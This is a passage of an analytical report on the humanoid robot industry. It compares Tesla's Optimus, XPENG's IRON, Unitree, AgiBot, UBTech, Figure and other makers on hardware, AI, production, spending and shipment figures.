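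All of these recordings show a person doing the task. To find out what happens when the robot does it, Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practice. Optimus would learn by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's Dactyl did, but with real robots as well as in simulation.

Practice on a real robot includes real friction, wear and motor delays, but it is slow and expensive. A simulation can restart at once after a hand drops a cube, but if Optimus drops a box of screws, somebody has to pick them up. Each attempt also wears down the robot's hand. Tesla also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, which is easy for a box on a shelf but harder for a cable that is only halfway into its socket.

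At 1,000 robots a week, Tesla would need 10 to 20 weeks to build enough robots for the Academy. Going by the figures from the December meeting, those robots would use 140,000 to 280,000 harmonic drives, or 6 to 12 percent of the world's annual output. The Academy helps explain why Tesla is making so many robots that it doesn't intend to sell. A robot that breaks down every few weeks is no use to a customer, but it can still produce training data if Tesla's technicians are there to repair it.

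However, Tesla is still changing the hand. When OpenAI researchers reran an older Dactyl network on updated equipment, it did far worse. Tesla would retrain its network for a new hand, so it shouldn't lose as much, but what thousands of robots learned with the V3's fingers may be less useful on the commercial version. Elluswamy has called the remaining differences between robots and people "minor", which suggests he expects such gaps to be easy to close, but Tesla hasn't shown that yet.

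### The AI5 chip and the promised video

Tesla plans to put its next chip, AI5, into Optimus around April 2027. Musk said in December that production of the chip would start in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla can meet both dates only if the chip arrives early in that quarter. Robots built before then will have an older computer, presumably the AI4 that Tesla uses in its cars.

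Musk said in October 2025 that AI5 would be "40 times better" than AI4, with Samsung and TSMC both making it in the United States, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That figure is hard to use without knowing what it measures. A faster chip mainly helps a robot by shortening the delay between seeing and acting. If a network takes 200 milliseconds for each calculation, a hand moving at half a meter per second travels 10 centimeters before the next result is ready. A chip that runs the same network five times as fast cuts this to 2 centimeters. Tesla could also use the extra speed to run a larger network. A faster chip won't repair a damaged gear or, by itself, solve the problems with the architecture.

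Tesla also wants to control its chip supply. Musk argued in July that without Terafab, Tesla's planned chip factory, the company wouldn't have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus. This extends the argument about harmonic drives to semiconductors, which cost far more to start making. At the time, Tesla had ordered equipment for a smaller development plant in Austin.

There is still little evidence of what the AI can do. Musk complained in July that the impressive robot demonstrations on the internet were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. Some of Tesla's own demonstrations were too. In October he promised to release, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks that aren't pre-programmed. The promise, as reported, doesn't rule out remote control. The two months end around December 21, and as of early December it isn't clear whether Tesla has released the video.

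In early December, Musk presented "Groktimus", a program that combines Tesla's vision technology for cars and robots with Grok, an AI model from Musk's company SpaceX. It controls a computer in real time and plays games (함, 2026, *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*). Musk had said in July that Optimus must be able to use touch screens, and that the same method of turning images into controls should work for a screen, a car and a body. Groktimus is some evidence that the method works for a screen. But moving a mouse pointer doesn't require lifting or holding objects, so the demonstration leaves out the parts of the problem that trouble Tesla most.

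### How much Tesla is spending

Tesla can afford a slow start. On September 30 it held $17.9 billion in cash and $27.6 billion in short-term investments, according to Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026). At a hypothetical $50,000 each, 20,000 Academy robots would cost $1 billion, about 2 percent of that money.

But Tesla's spending is rising quickly and its profits are falling. Research and development cost $2.76 billion in the third quarter, 69 percent more than a year earlier, while operating profit fell 56 percent to $718 million, according to 苏. Lambert (2026) calculated in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* that capital spending came to $13.01 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $4.73 billion in the third quarter. None of these totals separates Optimus from cars, data centers and chips. In July, Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said preparing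 Optimus for production was one of several reasons for higher operating expenses, but didn't say how much it cost.

In October Tesla lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion. It didn't say which projects would get less, so it's unclear how much the cut affects Optimus. Some of the difference may also come from when Tesla pays its bills. Lambert found that at the end of September Tesla hadn't yet paid for $3.67 billion of the equipment and construction on its books, up from $2.63 billion in June.

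Tesla's car business pays for nearly all of this. Musk expects Optimus to bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue in the long run, according to 克雷西, but Tesla so far reports no separate revenue from the robot.

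## XPENG's view: build the line, then use the robots in its own shops

Like Tesla, XPENG makes both the robot's AI and its body, and its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, also argues that carmaking is good preparation for making robots. The two companies differ most in where the first robots will work. Tesla keeps most of its robots for training and plans to send the first ones it sells into industrial jobs. Before selling IRON, XPENG wants to use it in its own showrooms to greet visitors and explain the cars.

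He Xiaopeng also has a defensive motive. He expects the biggest threat to carmakers to come from companies that master robotics and then start making cars, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). He therefore treats robots and cars as equally important. In June 2026 he took direct charge of the robotics unit, as Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026) reported.

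### What carries over from cars

The clearest example is the Turing chip, which XPENG designed for driving. Each IRON now has three of them, according to DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026). The cars and humanoids also share some software. TechNode's *XPENG releases TuringViT for smart driving and humanoid robots* (2026) describes a vision encoder that XPENG developed for both. This network condenses camera images into numbers that other networks can use.

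XPENG can also draw on its car division, where nearly 10,000 employees support the robot's development. XPENG's spending on robot research and development in 2026 is close to 3 billion yuan, or about 300,000 yuan per person if nothing went to parts or computing. So most of these employees presumably help only part of the time or stay on the car division's budget. The headcount is better evidence of how much expertise XPENG can call on than of the size of its robot team.

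XPENG's experience with automated driving, like Tesla's, should help its robots more with moving around than with using their hands. A robot crossing a showroom has to notice people, predict where they are going, follow a map and stop in time, much as a self-driving car does on a road.

He Xiaopeng said XPENG built its robot lines "completely from scratch – without any model to follow" (XPENG, 2026). The company can reuse its carmaking methods for inspecting parts and testing finished products, but not its car assembly machinery.

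### The robot at AI Day

XPENG showed the new IRON at its AI Day in Guangzhou on November 25, 2026. The robot gave a speech in Chinese and English, named the color of He Xiaopeng's clothes and answered reporters' questions, including whether it or He Xiaopeng was smarter. XPENG said the exchange was neither prerecorded nor remotely controlled, according to 凤凰网科技's *何小鹏：小鹏IRON人形机器人不做表演，要做能上岗的工作伙伴* (2026). If so, it was a good test of conversation and a limited test of vision, but it provided almost no evidence of what the hands can do.

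IRON is 170 centimeters tall and weighs 62 kilograms. It has 76 degrees of freedom, including 21 in each hand, figures that trade publications reported and XPENG confirmed in its September statement. It has more than 1,500 touch points, according to the AI Day presentation.

| | Version shown in November 2025 | Version shown in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom in all | 82 | 76 |
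| In each hand | 22 | 21 |
| Outside the hands (by subtraction) | 38 | 34 |
| Onboard computer | Three Turing chips, 2,250 TOPS | Three Turing chips, 2,250 TOPS |
| How XPENG describes the AI | Three models: VLT, VLA and VLM | Three levels: System 2, System 1 and System 0 |

The 2025 figures are from Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025). One TOPS is a trillion simple calculations per second.

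More than half of the current robot's degrees of freedom are in its two hands. The neck has three and the waist and hips have nine, which leaves 22 for the arms, the lower legs and any other joints. XPENG gave the lower totals in its August and September statements but didn't explain them. Fewer joints would make the robot cheaper to build and leave fewer parts that could break, which matters more for a product than for a stage show.

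The new robot looks plainer than the 2025 version, which walked like a fashion model, so smoothly that XPENG cut open the covering on its leg to show that nobody was inside. Adorno (2026), in *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy*, attributes the change to cost and scalability. XPENG's co-president, Brian Gu, told Adorno that a humanoid "doesn't require a catwalk, or a curvy body". He Xiaopeng added that dressing the robot could block its sensors, dull its sense of touch and interfere with cooling.

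XPENG says its robot's touch sensors cover more than 80 percent of the core areas of the hands, arms, hips, legs and feet, and can resolve details as fine as 1 millimeter, according to 智东西's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026). If each of the 1,500 touch points is a single sensor, the robot can't have that resolution over its whole body. Spaced 1 millimeter apart, the sensors would cover only 15 square centimeters, much less than one palm. Spread over a square meter of skin, they would be about 2.6 centimeters apart. The fine resolution probably applies only to small areas such as the fingertips, where the robot needs it most.

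The arm joints also measure force. XPENG claims they can detect less than 0.03 newton-meters, equivalent to a weight of about 5 grams at the end of a 60-centimeter arm. The limit is likely to be coarser in use. Holding a 4-kilogram arm straight out takes nearly 12 newton-meters, so a 1 percent error in the software's estimate of the arm's weight would hide a touch four times as strong as the claimed limit.

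IRON's hands are about the size of a man's and can perform 33 kinds of movement, including pinching, twisting and inserting. 智东西 mentions picking up a potato chip and taking out an egg. Both tasks are delicate but take little strength, and the list of movements doesn't include success rates. He Xiaopeng said the hands are still at an early stage and cannot yet use many tools. The robot also can't work in the rain.

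**Battery.** IRON works for an hour and a half after 20 minutes of charging and can dock by itself, standing or sitting. XPENG calls this round-the-clock service, but a robot that stops work to charge would be available about 82 percent of the time, or nearly 20 hours a day. A showroom doesn't need more than that, and a robot receptionist might be able to keep talking while it charges. XPENG says the solid-state battery stores 30 percent more energy than an ordinary lithium battery of the same weight. By late October the company had completed only small-scale production of it, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

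IRON tries to keep its balance when someone pushes it and bends its knees if it can't, which XPENG says reduces the energy of the impact by about 40 percent. If the robot's center of mass drops 80 centimeters, a fall releases around 490 joules, so about 290 would remain. That is about the energy of a 30-kilogram sack dropped from one meter, which is still enough to injure a child in the way. After a fall, the robot checks itself for faults and either gets up or cuts its power and calls for help.

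### How XPENG divides the AI

杨 (2026), in *小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构VLA 3.0*, compares the three levels to the brain, the cerebellum (which coordinates movement) and instinct. System 2 interprets the goal, reasons and plans. System 1 chooses actions that suit the surroundings and the state of the body. System 0 controls the joints in real time.

Suppose a visitor asks to see the car with the most luggage space. System 2 would identify the car and plan to lead the visitor there and describe the trunk. System 1 would choose the pace, the path around other customers, and when to turn and point. System 0 would keep the joints in their target positions and the robot upright. Information also passes from the lower systems to the higher ones, so System 2 can change the plan if a stroller blocks the aisle.

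This resembles the split Figure described for Helix, with a separate level for planning. The weak points are where the levels meet. For instance, System 2 may plan to lift the trunk lid without a reliable estimate of whether the hands can do it.

XPENG's names are confusing. "VLA 3.0" refers to the whole arrangement, while the vision-language-action model inside System 1 is the second generation, according to 东方财富网's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026). XPENG's 2025 model VLT (vision, language and thinking) may be doing part of System 2's job under a new name, so readers can't tell from the new labels alone how much of the AI is new.

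XPENG's cars and robots share an architecture but keep specialized abilities, according to Monika (2026) in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*. IRON's three chips let it run its models on board, so it relies less on a data center. It can map a new place by walking through it once, then navigate it even when the network is down.

XPENG disagrees with Altman's ranking of brain over body. In its AI Day announcement, *XPENG stellt die Turing Physical AI Architecture vor* (2026), it says the next breakthrough depends on developing the robot's intelligence together with the rest of the system.

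### The production line and the timetable

XPENG opened its robot production line on September 8, 2026, and the first IRON walked off it unaided. XPENG says machines carry out more than 80 percent of the core manufacturing processes. Most humanoid makers still assemble robots in small batches and partly by hand, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026).

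The 80 percent figure depends on what XPENG counts as a core process, and it is the share of processes automated, not the share of work. If a line had 50 core processes and machines did 40, the other ten might be fiddly ones, such as threading cables, and take most of the workers' time. At AI Day, He Xiaopeng called the assembly line fully automated. The September figure is a narrower claim and probably more accurate.

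The line includes more than 600 AI-based inspection items, and each robot has to pass over 1,000 tests before it leaves the factory. XPENG says key parts such as the legs and hands go through more than ten million test cycles, which could matter because Tesla has had trouble with fragile hands. A hand that closed every 10 seconds, day and night, would take a little over three years to reach ten million. But 凤凰网科技, which reported the figure, didn't say how heavy the loads were, or whether XPENG reached the total with one hand or by adding up tests of many parts.

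XPENG's announcement of the line gives neither its capacity nor the number of robots built. It does give a timetable, which Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026) reported in its latest form:

| When | What XPENG plans |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Start of hardware mass production, which it had earlier planned for the end of 2026 |
| First quarter of 2027 | Work as shopping guides in selected XPENG stores in China |
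| Second quarter of 2027 | Formal launch, with prices |
| Second half of 2027 | Rollout in other countries |

XPENG expects to add abilities through software updates after the robots leave the line. Updates can improve conversation or add a new route, but they can't fix a hardware fault such as a finger that wears out too soon. The stores will have had the robots for six months at most before the formal launch, so XPENG may have to choose between changing the hardware and keeping to its timetable.

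### Why a showroom is an easy place to start

In 2025, XPENG said IRON would begin with guided tours, shopping help and directing visitors, rather than in homes or factories, according to CGTN (2025). It also named the steelmaker Baosteel as a partner for industrial trials. The September 2026 plan again starts with XPENG's own sites, where the robots are to give tours, help customers and accompany patrols. TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026) reported instead that dangerous and highly repetitive tasks would come first, but XPENG's statement doesn't mention dangerous work.

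He Xiaopeng says IRON "certainly won't be a perfect employee" and is best at stable, repetitive tasks. Reception suits it because the body repeats a few movements (walking, turning and pointing). Most of the variety is in the conversation, since every visitor asks something different, and current AI models handle that well. The job also makes good use of what XPENG learned from driving.

Working as a guide requires little dexterity because much of the job can be done without touching anything. Xinhua's list of first tasks includes handling small items, but a brochure is light, hard to break and easy for a person to take from an imprecise grip. If IRON handed over 100 brochures a day and dropped 2 percent of them, a salesperson would have to pick up two. In a factory, the same failure rate on 1,000 parts a day would mean 20 interruptions and perhaps damaged parts.

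Opening a car door for a visitor, which is not on Xinhua's list, would be harder. If the robot pulls the handle with 40 newtons at a height of one meter, the effect on its balance is like moving its center of mass almost 7 centimeters toward the car. It has to lean back to compensate, then ease off as the door starts to move.

Another advantage is that XPENG controls the premises, so it can widen an aisle, keep a technician nearby or take the robot off the floor without breaking a contract with a customer. It also gets recordings of real visitors to improve its software. But its shops are not a strict test of demand, because they will presumably use IRON whether or not the robot saves them money.

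On November 27, two days after AI Day, eight IRONs received visitors, guided them around XPENG's stand at the Guangzhou Auto Show and explained the cars. This is close to the job XPENG plans for them, and a stronger demonstration than a speech. Gasgoo doesn't report how often staff had to step in. It says efficiency, stability and operating cost will decide whether other companies place orders.

### Whether the robot will be useful

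智东西 concluded from the same AI Day that IRON's abilities were still limited to guiding and explaining, and that the important test would be completing tasks in real settings. Adorno, who was at the event, noted that XPENG was on its ninth generation of robots and had not sold one. XPENG had said that IRON could get angry, but Adorno saw no sign of this in the demonstration.

He Xiaopeng replies that IRON is meant to be "a qualified working partner" rather than a giant toy or a display piece. Gu describes a robot that can go into offices, stores and lobbies. The critics mostly share this aim, but XPENG has not yet published workplace results that would show whether IRON can achieve it.

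It is unclear why a shop guide needs legs and 21 degrees of freedom in each hand, since a screen can explain a car and a robot on wheels can lead a visitor across a flat floor. He Xiaopeng argues that a robot must have human form, posture and behavior to fit into people's lives and work. XPENG adds that a human-like body lets it learn from recordings of people, much as Tesla does. Both arguments are about later jobs. For reception, the main benefit of the human shape may be that it attracts visitors, and that benefit will shrink as humanoids become common.

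### Who pays for it

Investors put more than $900 million into XPENG's robotics unit in August 2026, at a valuation of over $6.3 billion including the new money. IDG Capital led the round, and Gaorong Ventures, Tencent and Alibaba took part, according to XPENG's *More than $900 million raised* (2026). XPENG keeps a majority of the unit, and the investors own about 14 percent if all the money went into new shares.

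At the exchange rate 智东西 used, XPENG's robot research spending in 2026 comes to roughly $440 million, so the new money would cover about two years at that level. Production and foreign sales will add to the costs. Judging by the valuation, large investors expect a business to develop, but they set that valuation before XPENG had sold a robot.

He Xiaopeng said that selling a robot once wouldn't support sustained growth, so XPENG also plans to charge customers for software and for tokens, the units in which AI companies often measure the use of a model. Outside developers will be able to sell skills through a store. Subscriptions give XPENG a reason to keep improving robots it has already delivered, but customers can stop paying when the novelty wears off, so the plan depends on IRON staying useful.

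XPENG aims to sell a million robots a year by 2030. If it sold 1,000 in 2027, sales would have to grow tenfold every year after that to reach the target. It has not disclosed how many robots it will put in its own stores.

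## Makers that already sell or deploy humanoids

XPENG is preparing to sell its first IRON and Tesla keeps Optimus in-house, but other companies already ship thousands of humanoids. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, shipped about 9,700 and Hangzhou-based Unitree shipped more than 7,000, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

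These two companies and UBTech, in Shenzhen, sell many robots now and expect to make them more capable later. Figure, 1X, Boston Dynamics, Agility and Apptronik have placed far fewer, mostly with selected industrial customers or, in 1X's case, with households. The Chinese makers clearly lead in numbers, but whether they also lead in useful work is much harder to establish, because most of their robots go to laboratories, training centers and stages.

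### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and Counterpoint counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

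Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as a humanoid. Unitree excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its total, while Counterpoint's third-placed maker, Galbot, mainly sells them. When a robot counts as shipped also matters. According to Unitree's 2026 prospectus, the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. Customers had not yet formally accepted most of the robots that were shipped but not counted as sold.

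The research firm Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200 robots, according to CGTN (2026), about 1,300 below the company's own figure. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reported that Omdia ranked AgiBot first, with 5,168 of the roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide. Unitree's own figure would put it first and AgiBot second.

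Smart Analytics Global and the industry body report very different totals, but both put China's share at about 97 percent. By the lower count, makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in six months. The six brands with the most shipments in 2025 were all Chinese, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), which cites Omdia.

China also accounts for more than 85 percent of demand for humanoids, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). If Chinese customers bought only Chinese machines, Chinese makers sold at most about 12 percent of the world's humanoids abroad, or some 2,300 robots.

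Tesla may be closer to the leaders in production than in deliveries. AgiBot's 9,700 robots work out to about 370 a week, comparable to Tesla's reported output in August, but AgiBot's robots go to customers.

### Unitree sells cheap bodies at a profit

Unitree made robot dogs before it made humanoids, and it still earns about 40 percent of its revenue from them. Its prospectus shows how quickly the humanoid business grew:

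| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Humanoid revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 3 |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 107 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 868 |

Unitree's average humanoid price fell to about $25,000 in 2025, and much of the fall came from adding smaller robots. Its only humanoid in 2023 was the full-size H1, and it added the smaller G1 in 2024. The G1 now starts at 85,000 yuan (about $13,000) and the even smaller R1 Air at 29,900 yuan (about $4,500). Since the average price was about twice the G1's starting price, many customers must be buying better-equipped versions or larger robots.

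Unitree did this without anything like Tesla's Fremont line. It says it has no fixed production capacity because it moves workers between products as orders come in. At the end of 2025 it had 516 employees, rented all its buildings and owned production machinery that cost about 13 million yuan ($2 million). Contractors supply most of the assembly labor. Unitree designs its own motors, gears and joints and assembles the joints itself, but it buys simpler parts and outsources work such as machining and motor winding. This method can evidently produce several thousand small humanoids a year, but it may not work for a million.

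Unitree is also profitable, which is rare in this industry. Excluding one-off items, it earned 591 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1.7 billion. UBTech, which sells a wider range of products, lost 715 million on revenue of 2 billion.

Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 56 percent to 1.82 billion yuan ($273 million), according to Chen (2026) in *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026*. But third-quarter profit fell 17 percent while research spending rose 250 percent, Yicai Global (2026) reported in *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*. Z Finance (2026), in *宇树上市首份季报*, calculated that research spending equaled 19 percent of the quarter's revenue and that the gross margin had dropped to about 51 percent, from around 60 percent in 2025.

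The extra research money goes largely into AI. Unitree says it focused on the robot's body and movement control until 2024, and that by the end of 2025 it had not yet used its own general-purpose robot model widely in its products. It planned to spend 4.2 billion yuan from its stock market listing, almost half of it on such models. Unitree sold robots before investing heavily in AI models, the opposite order from OpenAI.

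### Who buys them

Research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, which cites the company's filing. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are Chinas humanoid robot makers racing* describes the buyers as mostly universities and government-backed projects. It is hard to identify the buyers more precisely because Unitree's five largest customers accounted for only 12 percent of sales in 2025, and dealers, whose customers it doesn't name, accounted for 38 percent.

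Shows are the most visible use of humanoids. Unitree's robots performed martial arts at China's televised Spring Festival gala in February 2026, and companies hire humanoids for concerts, openings and trade fairs. The robots repeat rehearsed routines, and audiences pay partly for the novelty. Unitree warns investors that falling demand for rentals could reduce demand for the makers' robots and start a price war.

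Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) notes that Unitree's robots are still used mainly for shows and research and do not yet work in factories on a large scale. In August, a day after the shares began trading, Caixin reported that founder Wang Xingxing thought factory work could not yet spread widely. The stock opened about 15 percent lower. Wang had good reason to say the opposite that week, so his remark deserves more weight than most executives' forecasts.

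Counterpoint's breakdown for the whole market gives a similar picture:

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate robots |
|---|---|---|
| Shows, research and producing training data | More than 60% | More than 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

The last column multiplies each share by a total of 22,000. By this estimate, around 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses, far more than all makers outside China produced. But a robot shipped to a factory may be there for a trial, and may be switched off for most of the week.

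Z Finance treats repeat orders, and customers paying after the first delivery, as the real test of the market. A laboratory that buys two humanoids may never need another, while a factory that saves money with two has a reason to order many more. Z Finance also cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some humanoid makers' stock market listings, partly because they doubted that revenue from government-supported projects would last.

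### Why Western researchers use Unitree robots

Unitree's humanoids were the most common at a Silicon Valley industry summit in December 2025, partly because US researchers buy them to test their own software, according to *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2025). Foreign customers provided 44 percent of Unitree's 2025 revenue, which includes sales of robot dogs and parts.

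Price is the obvious reason, since a university group can pay for a programmable version out of an ordinary grant, even though it costs more than the advertised starting price. Building a humanoid takes a team of engineers several years and would divert the group from research on learning to work on motors. The leading American makers mostly keep their robots for themselves and a few industrial partners, so a laboratory often can't buy one.

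Unitree had also released 43 open-source projects by February 2026, including simulated versions of its robots, programs for training them by reinforcement learning, tools for recording teleoperation and interfaces for sending commands to the joints. A student can train a network on a simulated G1, load it onto the real one and see within days whether it works. OpenAI spent years engineering Dactyl before its network could do something comparable with a cube.

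Early networks also make robots fall over, and a small robot hits the ground with less energy. If a 35-kilogram robot's center of mass drops half a meter, the fall releases about 170 joules, roughly a third of the energy released when XPENG's IRON falls. Unitree adds padding and parts that give way on impact to its robots.

Finally, researchers use Unitree's robots because other researchers do. Two groups with the same robot can run each other's code and compare results directly, and each new paper that uses the G1 makes it more convenient for the next group. Trade policy could change this, as Unitree lists US tariffs and restrictions as a risk to its foreign sales.

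None of this requires the robot to do a job well. A researcher may buy a G1 to work on a problem that is still unsolved, such as getting it to pick up a cup.

### AgiBot and UBTech: from stages to factories

AgiBot sells a wider range. Its small X2 is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for performances, the A series is full-size, and the G2 has two arms on a wheeled base for industrial work. Customers can also rent robots through AgiBot's SHAREBOT service.

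AgiBot took in almost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with Unitree's 1.15 billion, according to Z Finance. Dividing AgiBot's revenue by Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 robots gives about 206,000 yuan ($31,000) per robot, but the true average is lower if that revenue includes much besides humanoids. Full-size robots are a minority of AgiBot's shipments. In 2025, they made up 1,300 of about 5,200, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by CGTN (2026).

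UBTech focuses on carmakers and electronics factories. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to Unitree's prospectus, which cites UBTech's disclosures. It delivered roughly another thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its industrial robot, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. To meet the new target, it would have to ship about four times as many robots in the second half as in the first. Some of its large orders in 2025 came from centers that record training data rather than from factories.

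AgiBot has groups of G2 robots on production lines in China at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Counterpoint says the tasks ready for humanoids in electronics factories are standardized ones such as moving materials, sorting and inspection. In jobs like these, a robot repeats one short cycle for the whole shift, taking a part from a tray and putting it in the right place. Counterpoint names the two sites but doesn't say how many hours the robots work or how often people step in.

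In January 2026 a UBTech executive told the Financial Times that the company's Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality.

That could still be worth paying for. The Walker S2 changes its own battery, so it can keep working after the human shift ends. At 40 percent of a person's speed, a robot that worked 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in 8. But if it got stuck once an hour and a technician needed five minutes to restart it each time, the factory would pay for an hour and 40 minutes of skilled labor each day to replace one worker's shift. With one stop a day, it would pay for only five minutes.

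AgiBot itself has started to argue that shipments are a poor measure. On November 1 it proposed a unit called "Worken", for effective working time, which draws on the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and their productivity. One simple way to combine them would be:

useful hours = active robots × autonomous hours per robot × productivity compared with a person

By this formula, 100 robots that work 16 hours a day at 40 percent of human productivity provide 640 useful hours a day. If 80 of them are in a storeroom, the figure falls to 128, but the number shipped is the same. The unit will be informative only if AgiBot publishes results for its customers' sites, and if "autonomous" excludes time when someone is operating the robot remotely.

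### Figure's robot at the BMW plant

Western makers have shipped far fewer humanoids. Omdia estimated that Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped about 150 in 2025. These companies argue, in effect, that they learn more from a few robots working on real production lines than from many performing on stage.

The best-documented case is Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which Figure described in November 2025. Its Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and put them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. The robot had to place each part within 5 millimeters of its target. Figure, which ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, used its own AI.

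By the end of the 11-month project the robot was working ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday. Figure gave these totals:

- more than 1,250 hours of operation
- more than 90,000 parts loaded
- a contribution to more than 30,000 cars

Figure's target for a full cycle was 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The totals imply three parts per car, so a ten-hour shift at that pace would cover about 430 cars and 1,290 parts. Figure aimed to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift, which would still leave up to 13 misplaced parts to correct.

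Figure aimed for zero human interventions per shift but did not publish the actual number.

At 84 seconds per car, the robot would have needed about 700 hours for 30,000 cars, but it ran for 1,250. It may have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the line, working more slowly in the early months or stopped by a fault. At five ten-hour shifts a week, 1,250 hours is 25 weeks of work, about half the length of the project.

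Tesla is evidently not the only maker to have trouble with hands. Figure reported that the forearm was its robot's most common hardware failure, because it had to fit many moving parts, wires and heat sources into a small space. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

Fortune reported in April 2025 that BMW had only one Figure robot at a time doing the job. Working on one task for several months was still a far harder test than a demo. It showed that a humanoid could keep doing a repetitive factory job, though a conventional arm might have done it faster.

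### Agility, Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and 1X

Agility, in Oregon, has the most experience with paid warehouse work. Its robot Digit has legs that bend backwards like a bird's. At a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, Digit lifts totes (plastic storage boxes) off wheeled robots and sets them on a conveyor. GXO has paid for this as a service since June 2024, and by November 2025 Digit had moved 100,000 totes there.

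That averages fewer than 300 a day over the weekdays in between. A person who moved one every ten seconds would finish in under 50 minutes. The average doesn't show busy and idle periods, how many Digits shared the work, or how often staff helped them. Still, it suggests that the robot was slow to justify its use. O'Brien reports that in December 2025 Agility announced another customer, the online retailer Mercado Libre, for a distribution center in Texas.

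Apptronik, also in Texas, was at an earlier stage in 2025. Its Apollo robot was on trial at Mercedes-Benz, where it carried parts to workers on the assembly line. Apptronik had also arranged trials with GXO and with Jabil, a contract manufacturer that is also due to build Apollo. Customers can walk away after such trials, so the involvement of well-known companies is stronger evidence of interest than of results.

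Boston Dynamics has worked on legged robots for longer than any of these companies, and Lambert judged in October 2026 that it looked at least as far along as Tesla. In January 2026 it presented the production version of its electric Atlas and said that all the robots planned for that year were already committed to its controlling owner, Hyundai, and its research partner, Google DeepMind. Hyundai plans to have Atlas put car parts in the order the assembly line needs them, starting at its plant in Georgia in 2028. Until then, most of these robots are for training and testing, much like Tesla's, although Boston Dynamics can count them as deliveries.

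Unlike the other makers, 1X started with homes. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a soft-covered household robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first US deliveries for 2026. For chores NEO can't do on its own, the owner can schedule a time for a 1X employee to control the robot remotely, which raises privacy concerns.

In a Wall Street Journal test at the launch, a person controlled NEO through all the chores the reporter saw, and putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes. The test would count as zero autonomous hours in AgiBot's proposed unit. 1X expects recordings from customers' homes to reduce the need for operators.

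In December 2025, 1X also agreed to offer up to 10,000 robots between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, though none of those companies has to buy any.

### The makers compared

The delivery figures below mix company reports with analysts' estimates. Counts for the first half of 2026 are Counterpoint's.

| Maker | Robot | Units delivered | Main use | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
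| AgiBot | X2, A series, G2 | About 5,170 in 2025; about 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | Shows and rental, research, training data, some factory lines | Ngo, January 2026; Counterpoint Research, August 2026 |
| Unitree | G1, R1, H1, H2 | 5,511 in 2025; more than 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | Research, education, shows | Unitree's prospectus, May 2026; Counterpoint Research, August 2026 |
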